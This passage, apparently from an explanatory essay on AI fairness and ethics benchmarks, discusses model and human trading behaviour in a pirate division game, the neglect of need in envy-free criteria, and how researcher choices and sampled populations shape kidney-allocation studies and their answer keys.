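Models and people also traded differently. Every model took swaps that benefited both sides more than 80% of the time, while people took them less than half the time. But a substantial share of people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense. Most of the models never did, so a preference for mutual gain doesn't imply a willingness to make sacrifices.

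### Which claims the tests count

The fairness tests with pirates and household goods leave out need. Suppose a hospital has ten doses of a drug. One patient needs eight to survive, the other needs two, and extra doses help neither. Giving each patient five is envy-free because the shares are identical, but the first patient dies. Giving them eight and two is also envy-free, and both live. A model that checked only for envy could choose either division.

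The researchers in the kidney studies chose which facts about patients to include. Freedman and colleagues kept the three most popular characteristics and dropped dependants, which had 18 mentions in favour and 5 against. McElfresh and colleagues included dependants and left out general health. Criminal record had 9 mentions in favour and 4 against, so a designer who included every characteristic with net support would have had to include it too. As in voting on crash dilemmas, whoever writes the questions determines much of the outcome.

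The human answers come from particular groups too. Freedman and colleagues paid online workers about a dollar each, and said that a real kidney exchange would need to consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. Han and colleagues' data come mostly from the United States and Canada. A model that disagrees with these samples might agree with people elsewhere, or with people waiting for a kidney.

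Existing rules can't serve as a neutral answer key either. Fetzer quotes Dickerson as saying that people recognise the lack of one correct answer and "codify it via open debate into the allocative process", and that debate continues. American transplant services offer kidneys from dead donors to patients in an official order, but sometimes depart from it to place a kidney that might otherwise go to waste. This may save a life, but it passes over patients higher in the order. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines when software should follow the order, depart from it or leave the decision to people. A departure that led to a successful transplant would count as a mistake on a benchmark that scored obedience to the order, but as correct on one that scored successful transplants.
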